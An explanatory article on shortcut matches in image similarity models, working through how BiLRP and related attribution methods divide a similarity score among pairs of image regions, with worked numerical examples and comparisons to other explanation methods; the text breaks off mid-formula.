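# Shortcut matching in image similarity models: when two images match for reasons a person would not expect

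## What is a shortcut match?

An image similarity model compares two pictures and returns a similarity score, a number for how alike they are. Visual search engines use these models to find pictures that resemble a given one, and biologists use them to check whether the lynx or whale in a new photograph is an individual they already know. The score does not show which parts of the pictures produced it. A shortcut match is a high score that comes mainly from something the user does not care about, such as a wall, a caption or a patch of grass.

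In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) built a similarity model on VGG-16, a well-known image classification network, and gave it pairs of ordinary photographs. They applied BiLRP, a method that divides a similarity score among pairs of image regions, one region from each picture. Dividing a model's output among the parts of its input in this way is called attribution. For two photographs of different birds, the attribution assigned much of the score to the eyes, roughly as one would hope. For another pair, it traced the score to a small white calf at the right of the first picture, rather than to the two large animals a viewer would expect. The score alone would not have revealed this. This single pair was picked to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often such matches happen.

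### From two images to a ranking

A similarity model first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands in for the image from then on. In the model of Eberle and colleagues the numbers are the outputs of the last layer of VGG-16 before its classifier. An image of 128 by 128 pixels yields 512 maps of 4 by 4 values there, or 8,192 numbers, which they compressed to 100 to keep the attribution affordable. The model then compares the two lists. The simplest comparison is the dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

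a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Many systems use the cosine instead, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lists' magnitudes, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on how large the numbers are overall.

A toy embedding of two numbers shows how background can affect a similarity score. The first number is high when a certain stripe pattern is present, and the second is high when there is dry grass. (Real embeddings are seldom this tidy.) A photograph of a zebra in grass has the embedding (2, 3). The same zebra at a waterhole has (2, 0), and a different zebra in the same grass has (0.5, 3). The first photograph's dot product with the same zebra is 2×2 + 3×0 = 4, and with the different zebra it is 2×0.5 + 3×3 = 10. The cosines are 0.55 and 0.91. Both measures score the different zebra higher because they give grass and stripes equal weight.

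In an image search, the user's starting picture is the query and the stored pictures are the gallery. The system scores the query against every gallery image and sorts the gallery by score. Searching for other images of the same individual person or animal is called re-identification. A sorted list always has a top entry, even if the individual is not in the gallery, so a system that must answer "same" or "different" also needs a threshold, a score above which it declares a match. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but also accepts more false ones. Two images of different individuals can score above the threshold because they share a background.

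Researchers usually grade a ranking in two ways. Recall@1 is the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image is a correct match. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues, 2026) calls this Retrieval@1. Mean average precision (mAP) also reflects the rest of the ranking. Suppose a gallery holds two photographs of giraffe A, two of giraffe B and one of giraffe C. A user runs one query with a new photograph of A and another with a new photograph of B.

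| Query | Ranking of the gallery, best first | Top image correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, C, B, A, B | yes | (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75 |
| B | A, B, B, C, A | no | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |

One of the two queries has a correct image at rank 1, so Recall@1 is 50%. Average precision is calculated for each query by taking the share of images that are correct down to each correct image in the list, then averaging those shares. Query A has correct images at rank 1 (one out of one) and rank 4 (two out of four), so its average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for both queries, 0.67. It would be 1 only if every correct image ranked above every incorrect one for both queries.

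The 50% is only 10 percentage points above chance. Two of the five gallery images are correct for each query, so a random order would put a correct one on top 40% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues compute this chance rate separately for every dataset because it depends on the number of images in the gallery and how many of them are correct.

### Right matches and wrong reasons

The intended features of a task are the parts or properties of an image that should decide the match, such as stripes when the task is to tell individual zebras apart. A shortcut is any other feature that correlates with the right answer in the data at hand. If a photographer took most pictures of each zebra in its own patch of grass, grass is a shortcut in that collection because it helps identify the animal.

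*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts a little differently, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. It seems better here to leave failure out of the definition, because a shortcut can work for years if the pictures keep coming from the same places and cameras, and it is still a shortcut during that time.

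Getting a correct output for the wrong reason is called the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Eberle and colleagues stress that the observer infers an ability from the outcome of the experiment without investigating how the outcome came about.

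In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested PubMedCLIP, a model that computes embeddings of medical images, on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. The model gave pairs of these X-rays a high similarity, and BiLRP traced that similarity to text-like annotations on both scans. The match was correct, since both patients had the disease, but it was a shortcut match because the annotations are not signs of the disease.

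The same shortcut produces a plainly wrong match when it favors the wrong image, as with the two zebras in the same grass. Users are more likely to notice this, but a wrong match doesn't by itself show that the model used a shortcut. The model may have compared the zebras' stripes, as intended, and failed to tell two similar patterns apart.

Sometimes both the object and the shortcut support a match. Upadhyay and colleagues call datasets in which this is common "overdetermined". If the same zebra stands in the same grass in both pictures, either the stripes or the grass might have been enough for a match, so it is hard to say which one the match depends on. The pictures would still match if the background changed, which is a good reason not to count this as a shortcut match, but one can learn this only by changing the background.

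Accuracy cannot distinguish a sound match from a correct match made through a shortcut. Recall@1 and mAP depend only on the order in which a model ranks the gallery and the identity of the animal in each picture. Two models that produce the same order therefore get the same scores, even if one relies on stripes and the other on grass. Adding test pictures does not help if they also show each animal in its usual place. Telling the models apart requires pictures for which the shortcut would give a wrong match.

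Upadhyay and colleagues make such pictures by editing. They run the same search with the full images, with everything but the animal painted over, and with only the animal painted over. On a dataset of humpback whales, two animal re-identification models, MiewID and MegaDescriptor, reach almost the same Retrieval@1 with the full images, 88.8% and 88.2%. With only the animal visible, they reach 83.6% and 84.8%. With the animal painted over, MiewID still finds the right whale for 72.1% of the queries and MegaDescriptor for 28.4%, where chance is 0.1%. Since 83.6% and 72.1% add up to 155.7%, MiewID must have found the right whale both from the animal alone and from the rest of the picture alone for at least 55.7% of the queries.

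The 72.1% measures what a model can recover from the surroundings alone, and the model may rely on something else when the whale is in view. The researchers say that a high value does not prove a model is failing. Some of the 72.1% may also reflect good evidence, because covering the whale's tail with a flat patch of colour leaves its outline visible, and the outline is one of the features people use to identify humpbacks. The gap between the two models is still large, and the ordinary accuracy figures do not show it.

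An average can also hide errors that a shortcut is already causing. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on the PubMedCLIP embeddings to detect COVID-19, and its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The scans came from two collections. The classifier made no mistakes on one, but on the other, which was more varied, it flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19 as positive. Someone who did not know about the two collections, or did not check them separately, would have seen only the 88.6%.

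### What counts as a shortcut depends on the task

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle against a brick wall. If a user wants to find that bicycle again, a match based on the wall is a shortcut match. The same match would not be a shortcut for a user who wants to know which street the photograph shows, because the wall is what that user is trying to match. The pixels, embeddings and score may be identical in both searches. Whether a match is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the user wanted, and cannot be determined by inspecting the model alone.

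Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which features should count towards a match. Eberle and colleagues also modelled the similarity of astronomical tables in textbooks from the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries. They first had to specify whether numbers, style or layout should count, and they chose the numbers. Part of the similarity score from a model built on VGG-16 features came from the tables' borders, which was a fault given that choice, though a match on borders might have been useful to a historian of printing. Upadhyay and colleagues faced a similar decision about body outline. They treat it as an intended feature for whale tails and dorsal fins, and as a shortcut for species that people recognise by their coat pattern. They decide this for each dataset, not for each model, so that nobody can change the definition to make a result look better. Even the background can be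 fair evidence if an animal stays in one place.

Users often ask for "similar" pictures without stating the task. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes a metric that lets the user name the aspect to compare. Between frames of one video, its overall score varies mostly with the camera angle and the sunlight, but a user who asks about the handle of a cup can get a score that varies with the handle's position. It would be odd to call the overall score mistaken, because it reflects whatever varies most when the user hasn't named an aspect.

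The white calf is another example. Eberle and colleagues present it as a match that a user would not expect, but they don't name a task that it fails. The calf is irrelevant if the user wanted the large animal, but it is decent evidence of similarity if they wanted farm scenes. Without a specified task, we can only call the match unexpected.

### How far models and people differ

Psychologists usually measure which images people expect to match with the odd-one-out test, which asks which of three pictures does not belong. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) attribute this to superficial features such as background colour and texture. The study behind that example, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler,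 Greff and colleagues, 2025), compared models with people on pictures from broadly different categories. The models made the majority's choice in 36% to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing and 62% agreement among people. Further training on simulated human judgements raised the models to between 66% and 69%, so the gap is not a fixed property of neural networks.

Human judgement is not a firm standard for similarity either. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 volunteers which of two pairs was more similar. On the 100 comparisons that used only images, the choices of five image-text models matched the human majority's 58.5% to 63.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But across the whole study, which also used words, the volunteers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*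 (2026) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgements depend on context and direction, so a person may find one thing more like another than the other way round. The dot product of two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry.

Agreement between people and a model can also be misleading. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared human odd-one-out choices with those of VGG-16, the network in the white calf example. People relied mostly on what things are, while the network relied mostly on how they look, and in some cases they made the same choice for different reasons.

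## How can a similarity score be divided among pairs of image regions?

To learn what a match rests on, one has to trace the score back to the pictures. This is easiest with a linear model, which computes every number in the embedding as a weighted sum of the image's features. Let x be the list of features in the first image, x′ the list for the second, and W the table of weights, with one column Wᵢ for each feature i. Eberle and colleagues start from the fact that the dot product of the two embeddings is then a sum over pairs of features:

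y = ⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ = Σ ⟨Wᵢ, Wᵢ′⟩ xᵢ x′ᵢ′

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, and the sum runs over every pair of a feature i from the first image and a feature i′ from the second. A pair adds a lot to the score when both features are strong and their columns of weights in the model are similar. If the two columns point in opposing directions, the pair lowers the score.

Suppose the only features are an object and grass. The object's column is (1, 0) and the grass's column is (1, 2), so the first embedding number responds to both features and the second only to grass. The first image has an object strength of 3 and a grass strength of 2, and the second has 1 and 3. Their embeddings are (5, 4) and (4, 6), and the score is 5×4 + 4×6 = 44. The dot product of the object's column with itself is 1, that of the two different columns is also 1, and that of the grass's column with itself is 5.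 The 44 therefore divides like this:

| | Object in second image | Grass in second image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in first image | 1×3×1 = 3 | 1×3×3 = 9 | 12 |
| Grass in first image | 1×2×1 = 2 | 5×2×3 = 30 | 32 |
| Total | 5 | 39 | 44 |

The object is the stronger feature in the first image, but 68% of the score comes from matching grass with grass because grass has a larger weight. One unit of grass in both images adds 5 to the score, while one unit of the object in both adds only 1.

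The four inner cells of the table are a second-order attribution, which gives a score to each pair of regions, one from each image. A first-order attribution gives each region of an image a single score, and these scores are usually shown as a heat map.

### What a heat map on each image leaves out

Keeping only the total for each region turns the table into two heat maps. The first image then has 12 on the object and 32 on the grass, and the second has 5 on the object and 39 on the grass. Both maps add up to 44. But a viewer who sees 12 on the object in the first image will probably conclude that the model matched the object to some extent, when 9 of those 12 come from pairing the object with the grass in the second image.

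Heat maps can even hide which regions the model matched. For example, a picture of a brown dog on a white rug and one of a white dog on a brown rug might have a similarity score of 20, with each heat map placing 10 on the dog and 10 on the rug. The model may have matched dog with dog and rug with rug, or it may have matched each dog with the rug of the same colour in the other picture. The heat maps would be identical in both cases, and only the table of pairs could distinguish them.

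*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) gives the general reason why first-order methods do not suffice. The similarity score multiplies the two embeddings together, so each feature's effect depends on the other embedding. If the grass in the second image doubles from 3 to 6, the grass in the first image goes from 32 points to 62, although the first image has not changed.

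### From a linear model to a deep network

A deep network has no single table of weights from which to read the pair scores. The standard substitute is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a chosen reference point. The expansion starts with the function's value at that point, adds a term for the change in each single feature, then a term for each pair of features, and so on. For a similarity score, with the reference images written as x̃ and x̃′, it looks like this:

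y(x, x′) = y(x̃, x̃′) + (single-feature terms) + Σ [∇²y]ᵢᵢ′ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(x′ᵢ′ − x̃′ᵢ′) + …

The symbol ∇²y stands for the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry for i and i′ measures how much the effect of feature i on the score changes when feature i′ in the other image changes. A good second-order attribution needs a reference point at which the pair terms account for the whole score, but Eberle and colleagues point out that such a point is hard to find for an arbitrary network.

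They therefore restrict the method to networks in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, has this property if no unit adds a constant of its own, called a bias. For such a network the reference point can be a nearly black copy of each picture. The score there is almost zero, which removes the starting value. The single-feature terms also vanish, because changing a pixel in one picture cannot affect the dot product while the other embedding is zero. Only the pairs remain:

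y(x, x′) = Σ [∇²y(x, x′)]ᵢᵢ′ xᵢ x′ᵢ′

Eberle and colleagues call this method Hessian × Product. In the object and grass example, the Hessian entries are the column products 1, 1, 1 and 5, so the formula gives the same table.

The pair scores add up exactly to y, but they can still be too noisy to be useful. In deep networks, gradients become larger, more erratic and less informative with every added layer, a problem researchers call shattering. Hessian × Product multiplies one gradient from each image, so its scores contain the noise of both. The resulting map can be full of large values that cancel each other, which makes it hard to interpret even though its total is right. For example, +500 and −456 add up to 44, just as +3 and +41 do.

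### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that researchers first developed for image classifiers, reduces this noise by working backwards one layer at a time. It begins with the value of one output and calls this value relevance. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until all of it reaches the pixels. If aⱼ is the activation of a neuron j in the lower layer and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to a neuron k above it, the rule is

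Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) ] Rₖ, where ρ(w) = w + γ max(0, w)

The setting γ, which is zero or more, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Its effect is easiest to see when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 to divide between two inputs that contribute +11 and −10. The inputs' relevances sum to 1 whatever the value of γ, but with γ = 0 they are 11 and −10, each far larger in magnitude than the total. With γ = 0.1 they are 5.8 and −4.8, and with γ = 0.5 they are 2.5 and −1.5.

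*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a study of LRP for image models, describes γ as a trade-off between a cleaner map and a fair balance of positive and negative evidence. A high γ can understate regions that count against a match. The total is the same for every γ, so it cannot be used to choose the value.

BiLRP (bilinear layer-wise relevance propagation) applies the same idea to pairs of neurons, one from each image:

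Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ [ aⱼ aⱼ′ ρ(wⱼₖ) ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) / Σⱼⱼ′ aⱼ aⱼ′ ρ(wⱼₖ) ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) ] Rₖₖ′

At the top of the network, the relevance comes directly from the dot product. In the example, the first embedding numbers give 5×4 = 20 and the second give 4×6 = 24. A first number paired with a second gets no relevance because the dot product never multiplies them. In lower layers, a pair of neurons receives relevance if both are active and they feed a pair above that has relevance to pass on. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in a small area, need a slightly different rule that gives the relevance to the input that supplied that value.

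Eberle and colleagues derive the rule with a separate Taylor expansion at each layer, instead of one for the whole network. For a pair of neurons k and k′, the reference point is where both are just about to switch off. The derivation reaches it by lowering the activations that feed them, and a γ above zero lowers those with positive weights faster. As with the nearly black pictures, the starting value and the single-neuron terms are zero at that point. The derivation treats the influence of the layers above as constant near these activations, which is an approximation. With γ = 0, BiLRP is identical to Hessian × Product, so any improvement over that baseline comes from γ.

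The final step to the pixels needs separate treatment because a method that multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient gives black pixels, whose value is zero, no relevance. Such a method could miss a shortcut based on a dark background or a black border. Eberle and colleagues use a separate rule for the first layer that accounts for the range of pixel values. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), which applies LRP to an animal re-identification model, measures each pixel against the mean colour of its image. Black pixels can then receive relevance, although pixels of the mean colour cannot.

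### When the parts add up to the score

If the network consists of ReLU layers and all its biases are zero, BiLRP is conservative, meaning that the scores of all the pairs add up to the similarity score. This is because each layer divides all of the score it receives. Conservation makes a statement such as "68% of the score is grass matched with grass" meaningful.

Trained networks generally have biases. The part of an activation that comes from a bias does not come from any pixel, so the method cannot assign it to one. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) used 300 samples to compare the relevance that reached the words in a sentence similarity model with the embedding values it was meant to explain. The relevance rose with those values but did not equal them, a difference they attribute to biases. Under Hessian × Product, they found no relation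 between the two.

Percentages can also be confusing when some pairs have negative scores. If object pairs add 60 and background pairs subtract 16, the score is 44 and object pairs account for 136% of it. In such cases, reporting the positive and negative amounts separately is clearer.

### Making the computation affordable

An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixel positions, so two such images have about 268 million pairs. Passing relevance back through a table of that size at every layer would be hopeless. Eberle and colleagues prove that the calculation splits into two halves, one for each image, which can stay separate until the end:

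BiLRP(y, x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

Here φₘ is the m-th number in the embedding. For each of these numbers, ordinary LRP is run separately on each image, which gives two maps. The outer product ⊗ multiplies every value in one map by every value in the other, which gives a table of products. Adding the tables for all the embedding numbers gives exactly the same attribution as the rule for pairs.

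In the object and grass example, the first embedding number of the first image is 5, with 3 from the object and 2 from the grass. In the second image it is 4, with 1 from the object and 3 from the grass. The outer product multiplies each part from the first image by each part from the second, giving 3 for object–object, 9 for object–grass, 2 for grass–object and 6 for grass–grass. The second embedding number comes only from grass, which supplies 4 in the first image and 6 in the second, so it adds 24 to grass–grass. The totals are 3, 9, 2 and 30, as before.

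This takes one LRP pass per embedding number and image. The VGG-16 model's embeddings have 8,192 numbers, so each pair of images would need 16,384 passes. Compressing the embeddings to 100 numbers reduces this to 200. Eberle and colleagues compressed them with a random projection, a layer with random weights, and found the resulting attributions detailed enough. However, these attributions divide the score of the compressed embeddings, which only approximates the original score. If the random weights follow a normal distribution, the typical error with 100 numbers is 10% to 14% of the product of the two embeddings' magnitudes. An error of that size is acceptable for seeing which regions matter, but too large for explaining why one gallery image scored slightly higher than another.

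Vasileiou and Eberle note that an image's maps do not depend on its partner, so they can be reused. Explaining one query against 1,000 gallery images takes 100 passes for each of the 1,001 images, about half as many as recomputing the maps for every pair. After that, a new query against the same gallery needs only 100 more. Storing the maps is also a burden, since memory use grows with the size of both the embedding and the input, as Opitz and colleagues observe.

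Nobody can inspect 268 million pair scores, so Eberle and colleagues sum them over pairs of 8-by-8-pixel patches. Each image has 256 patches, which gives 65,536 pairs. This pooling leaves the totals unchanged, but the drawing loses information because the procedure drops weak connections, caps strong ones and sets the opacity of the rest by their score. Kauffmann and colleagues, who ran BiLRP on several models built on ResNet-50, another convolutional network, also leave values near zero out of their pictures.

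This matters for shortcuts because a background often covers a large area. Hundreds of weak links between two lawns could together contribute more to the score than a single strong link between two faces, but the drawing might show only the link between the faces. Eberle and colleagues warn that contributions spread over many features can become invisible at some drawing settings. It is safer to judge a background by adding up the pair scores before drawing anything. The patches need not be square. With a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, one can group all pairs into object–object, object–background and so on, and make a table like the one for grass.

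### A test with known matches

An attribution is hard to check on photographs because nobody knows which regions the network matched. Eberle and colleagues therefore built an artificial task with a known answer. They trained a small network to reproduce the output of a simple program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits. Since the count comes entirely from matching digits, a good attribution of the network's score should connect those digits and no others.

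The network received each digit as a list of ten numbers. The researchers made the lists for different digits correlated so that the task was not too easy. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and an embedding of 50 numbers. After 10,000 training steps, its mean squared error was about 0.001, and they considered the problem solved. They summed each attribution into a 6-by-6 table of digit pairs, measured that table's cosine similarity to the table of true matches, and averaged the results over many examples.

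They compared BiLRP with three baselines. The first, saliency, squares the product of the two input values and ignores the network, so it did not distinguish matching from non-matching digits. The second squares the Hessian entries and did no better. The third, Hessian × Product, came much closer to the true matches but gave negative scores to some pairs that should have had none. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed most of these negative scores and agreed most closely with the true matches. Agreement was highest when γ was small but not zero.

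The result supports using a positive γ, but it is little help in choosing the value for photographs. This network is far smaller than VGG-16, and the researchers could check different settings against known matches. For VGG-16, they lowered γ in steps from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last ones, with no known matches to confirm the choice. BiLRP's finding of the white calf in one pair of animal pictures therefore depends on settings that the digit test did not check.

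### What changes when the score is a cosine

The formulas so far split a dot product. The simplest way to split the cosine instead is to divide every pair score by the product of the two embeddings' magnitudes. In the example, the magnitudes are √41 and √52, whose product is about 46.2, so the cosine is 44 / 46.2 = 0.95. The grass–grass pair contributes 0.65 to the cosine, and its share is still 68%.

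This treats the magnitudes as constants, but they depend on the images too. If the object's value in the first image rises from 3 to 4, the dot product rises from 44 to 48, but the cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.92 because the second image is mostly grass. The object in the first image contributes +0.26 to the cosine if the magnitudes are held constant. When they are allowed to vary, multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives −0.09 for the object and +0.09 for the grass.

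The last two numbers always cancel. Scaling all of an image's features by the same positive factor leaves the cosine unchanged, so the image's gradient-based contributions must add up to zero. For this reason, Nishankar and colleagues hold the magnitudes constant when they attribute the cosine between two views of the same picture. That seems the right choice for dividing a score into parts, but finding out how the score would change if a part changed requires editing the image.

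A gallery image may outrank another with the same matching parts because it contains less unrelated material, which lowers its embedding's magnitude and raises its cosine similarity to the query. Many embeddings also share a large component with all the others in a collection. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* reports generally high cosine similarities between its image embeddings, so its relevance maps for different comparison images look much alike. An attribution of a single high score may therefore show mainly what the collection has in common rather than what distinguishes the match.

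### Extending the method to transformers

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, whose weights stay fixed after training. Many newer similarity models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each layer updates every patch by mixing in information from the others. Attention weights, which the model recalculates for every image, control how much each patch takes from each of the others. The layer multiplies these weights by the information from the patches. Both depend on the image, and the LRP rule for fixed weights does not determine how to divide the relevance between them.

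Transformers also normalise their activations, dividing them by a measure of their spread. As with the cosine, scaling the input leaves the output unchanged, so without a special rule the relevance adds up to zero.

Vasileiou and Eberle solved both problems for text by treating the attention weights and the divisors as constants during the backward pass. This makes both steps linear, so the usual rule applies. For GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, they assign relevance in proportion to the activations. They left BiLRP's outer products unchanged. With embeddings of 768 numbers, each pair of sentences requires 1,536 passes, which took about two minutes on a GPU with 12 GB of memory.

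When the attention weights are held constant, no relevance flows through them, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains. If a caption in a photograph causes the model to draw more heavily on the patch that shows a lorry's door, the attribution would credit the door and give the caption no credit for that influence. The AttnLRP method does send relevance through the attention weights. However, in a comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, its rule preserved only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for constant weights, where 1 would be a complete division of the score. On one standard vision transformer, AttnLRP was better at placing the highest relevance on the labelled object. This is a doubtful advantage for studying shortcuts, because the highest relevance should not be on the object if the model relied on the background. *What Does Animal Re-Identification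 Learn?* also uses constant weights for DINOv3, the vision transformer it examines, because they preserved relevance substantially better.

A map can also leave out relevance that comes from position. Transformers add a code to each patch that marks its location, and AttnLRP does not trace the relevance assigned to this code. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) traced it in an image classifier and obtained maps that covered whole objects, while the AttnLRP maps highlighted scattered patches. If the same holds for similarity models, part of the score for two photographs with the same framing might come from where things are in the picture, and a map that leaves out the code would not show that part.

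An implementation can also fail without warning. Nishankar and colleagues found that a single normalisation layer without its special rule can reduce the total relevance to zero. The map may still look convincing, because some pixel always has the highest value. Their software stops if it finds such a layer. Comparing the total relevance with the similarity score would catch the same fault and takes little computation.

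To test whether BiLRP finds the right pairs in a transformer, Vasileiou and Eberle devised a counterpart to the digit task. They trained BERT, a widely used text model, to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the correct pairs were known. BiLRP's attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the correct pairs. The Hessian × Product baseline reached 0.62, which was lower than the 0.67 obtained without any attribution method, by comparing the model's embeddings of the individual words.

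They also started from a fully masked sentence, restored its words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the embedding returned to its original value. For BERT on everyday sentences, the area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was 7.8 for BiLRP, 11.0 for Hessian × Product and 10.3 for a random order. This is good evidence that BiLRP identifies the important words. It is weaker evidence that BiLRP pairs them correctly, because the researchers first summed each word's scores over the whole of the other sentence, so the test would not detect wrong matches.

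These tests of pairs use text. Nishankar and colleagues applied their rules to images in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but they produced one map per image. BiLRP needs only an LRP map for each embedding number, so their rules should in principle work with it, and the computation needed would again grow with the size of the embedding.

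## What other methods show why two images matched?

BiLRP needs a suitable propagation rule for every type of layer in the network, and the computation it needs grows with the size of the embedding. Other methods avoid one or both of these limitations. Some still score pairs of regions, while others leave out the pairs to make the explanation easier to compute or read.

### Splitting the score at the last layer

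The method that takes the least computation does not go back through the network. Many convolutional networks end in a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers, and a pooling layer condenses the grid into a single list, the embedding. In *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019) used this structure to divide the similarity score among the positions.

With average pooling, the embedding β is the mean of the lists αₚ at all K × K positions. Putting that mean into the formula for the cosine gives

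cosine = Σₚ Σ_q (αₚ · α′_q) / (K⁴ |β| |β′|)

where p runs over the positions in the first image and q over those in the second. Stylianou and colleagues make the substitution for one image at a time, which gives one heat map per image. Making it for both, as here, gives a score for every pair of positions. In either case the parts add up exactly to the cosine.

Suppose the last layer has only two positions, one over the object and one over the grass. Their vectors are (3, 0) and (2, 4) in the first image, and (1, 0) and (3, 6) in the second. The four dot products between the images are 3, 9, 2 and 30, which match the linear model's table for the object and the grass. Averaging divides each product by 4, so their shares of the total stay the same.

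Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each number across the grid. Stylianou and colleagues assign that value to the position it came from, split it evenly if several positions tie, and set that number to zero everywhere else. In the example, the embeddings become (3, 4) and (3, 6), and their dot product is 33. Of this, 9 comes from the object paired with the grass and 24 from grass paired with grass. The object in the second image contributes nothing because its first number is 1 and the grass's is 3. If someone removed that grass, the object's 1 would become the largest value, and the score would fall to 3 instead of 0. The map doesn't show this because it leaves out values below the maximum.

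A more serious limit is that late layers mix information from different parts of the image. In the VGG-16 model of the white calf example, each position in the 4-by-4 grid appears to stand for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but earlier layers have mixed in information from well outside that square. A position over a zebra may hold information about the grass around it, so a low share for the background is weak evidence that the model ignored the background. Stylianou and colleagues also enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the picture, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

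The maps can still explain puzzling matches. For two rooms in different hotels, the map highlighted similar light fixtures mounted on the headboards. Stylianou and colleagues found that on 1,000 pairs of face images, the ten embedding numbers that contributed most made up less than 30% of the score on average. Earlier tools that drew only those ten therefore left out most of the score. Because the map's values add up to the score, they could sum the values over a chosen region and re-rank the gallery by that sum, for example to find hotels with a similar bedspread.

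In 2021, Zhu, Yang and Chen used final-layer features to show how strongly individual points in two images match. In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) say that this method gives true pairings but lacks fine detail and doesn't show all the pairings in a single picture.

### Covering parts of an image

Someone who cannot see inside the network can cover part of an image and check how the similarity score changes. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) adapts several such methods from image classification. RISE, which did best on most of the paper's measures, hides random sets of regions in the query image and scores each altered copy against the unchanged second image. A pixel is marked as important if the copies in which it was hidden have a low average score.

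This gives one heat map for the query, and swapping the two images gives another for the second image. Neither map shows which part of one image matches which part of the other. Hiding parts of both images could in principle reveal these pairs, but N versions of one image and M of the other make N × M combinations to compare. The results can also conflict, as in Plummer and colleagues' example of two garments that match because both have a special button. Hiding one button lowers the score, but hiding both may leave it high, because the garments are alike again. In their tests, altering only the query generally gave better maps than altering both images, though the difference was small on animal pictures.

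A heat map on a necklace does not show whether the model matched its colour, its shape or its material. Plummer and colleagues therefore developed SANE, a method that adds a word to each map. They trained a second network to predict attributes such as "golden" or "striped" and to locate them in the image. SANE then ranks the attributes by a weighted sum of three quantities: the second network's confidence that the attribute is present, how well the attribute's location agrees with the heat map, and how much the attribute influences the similarity model in general.

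To test the chosen attribute, they replaced the query with images that lacked it but were otherwise as similar as possible. On animal pictures, this lowered the similarity score by 24.1%, compared with 8.5% for a random attribute. The third quantity alone, which ranks the attributes in the same order for every pair, lowered the score by 22.0%. So most of the improvement on animals came from knowing what the model responds to in general rather than from explaining the particular match. On fashion pictures, the full method lowered the score by 11.8% and the third quantity alone by 8.5%.

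They also asked 59 people to guess which of two images the model had scored as more similar to a third. On fashion pictures, people were right 66.0% of the time with no explanation, 68.9% with SANE's attributes and 56.7% with heat maps, yet everyone who saw the heat maps called them helpful. On animal pictures, people were right 42.0% of the time with no explanation, 53.8% with heat maps and 61.3% with attributes. Each person answered ten questions, and the study had seven versions, so each figure rests on fewer than 90 answers on average, and the nine-point fall with heat maps on fashion pictures could be chance. The result is still a reason not to treat users' approval of an explanation as proof that it informed them.

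SANE's list of attributes also limits its use for finding shortcuts. SANE assumes that at least one attribute in the image explains the score and always returns one. If the list has no word for a watermark or a type of camera, SANE will return something else. Masking has stayed in use more than the attribute list has, and newer methods use it to recover the pairs that a single heat map leaves out.

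### Fading the image in from a blank one

Integrated Jacobians are a second-order method that uses gradients and needs no special rules for individual layers. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived them for text models. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended them to CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and another for captions. (Möller and Moeller are the same researcher.)

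The method compares each input with a blank reference. For a picture the reference is a black image, and for a caption it is a row of padding tokens, placeholders without content. If f is the similarity score, a and b are the two inputs and r and r′ are their references, the quantity it divides is

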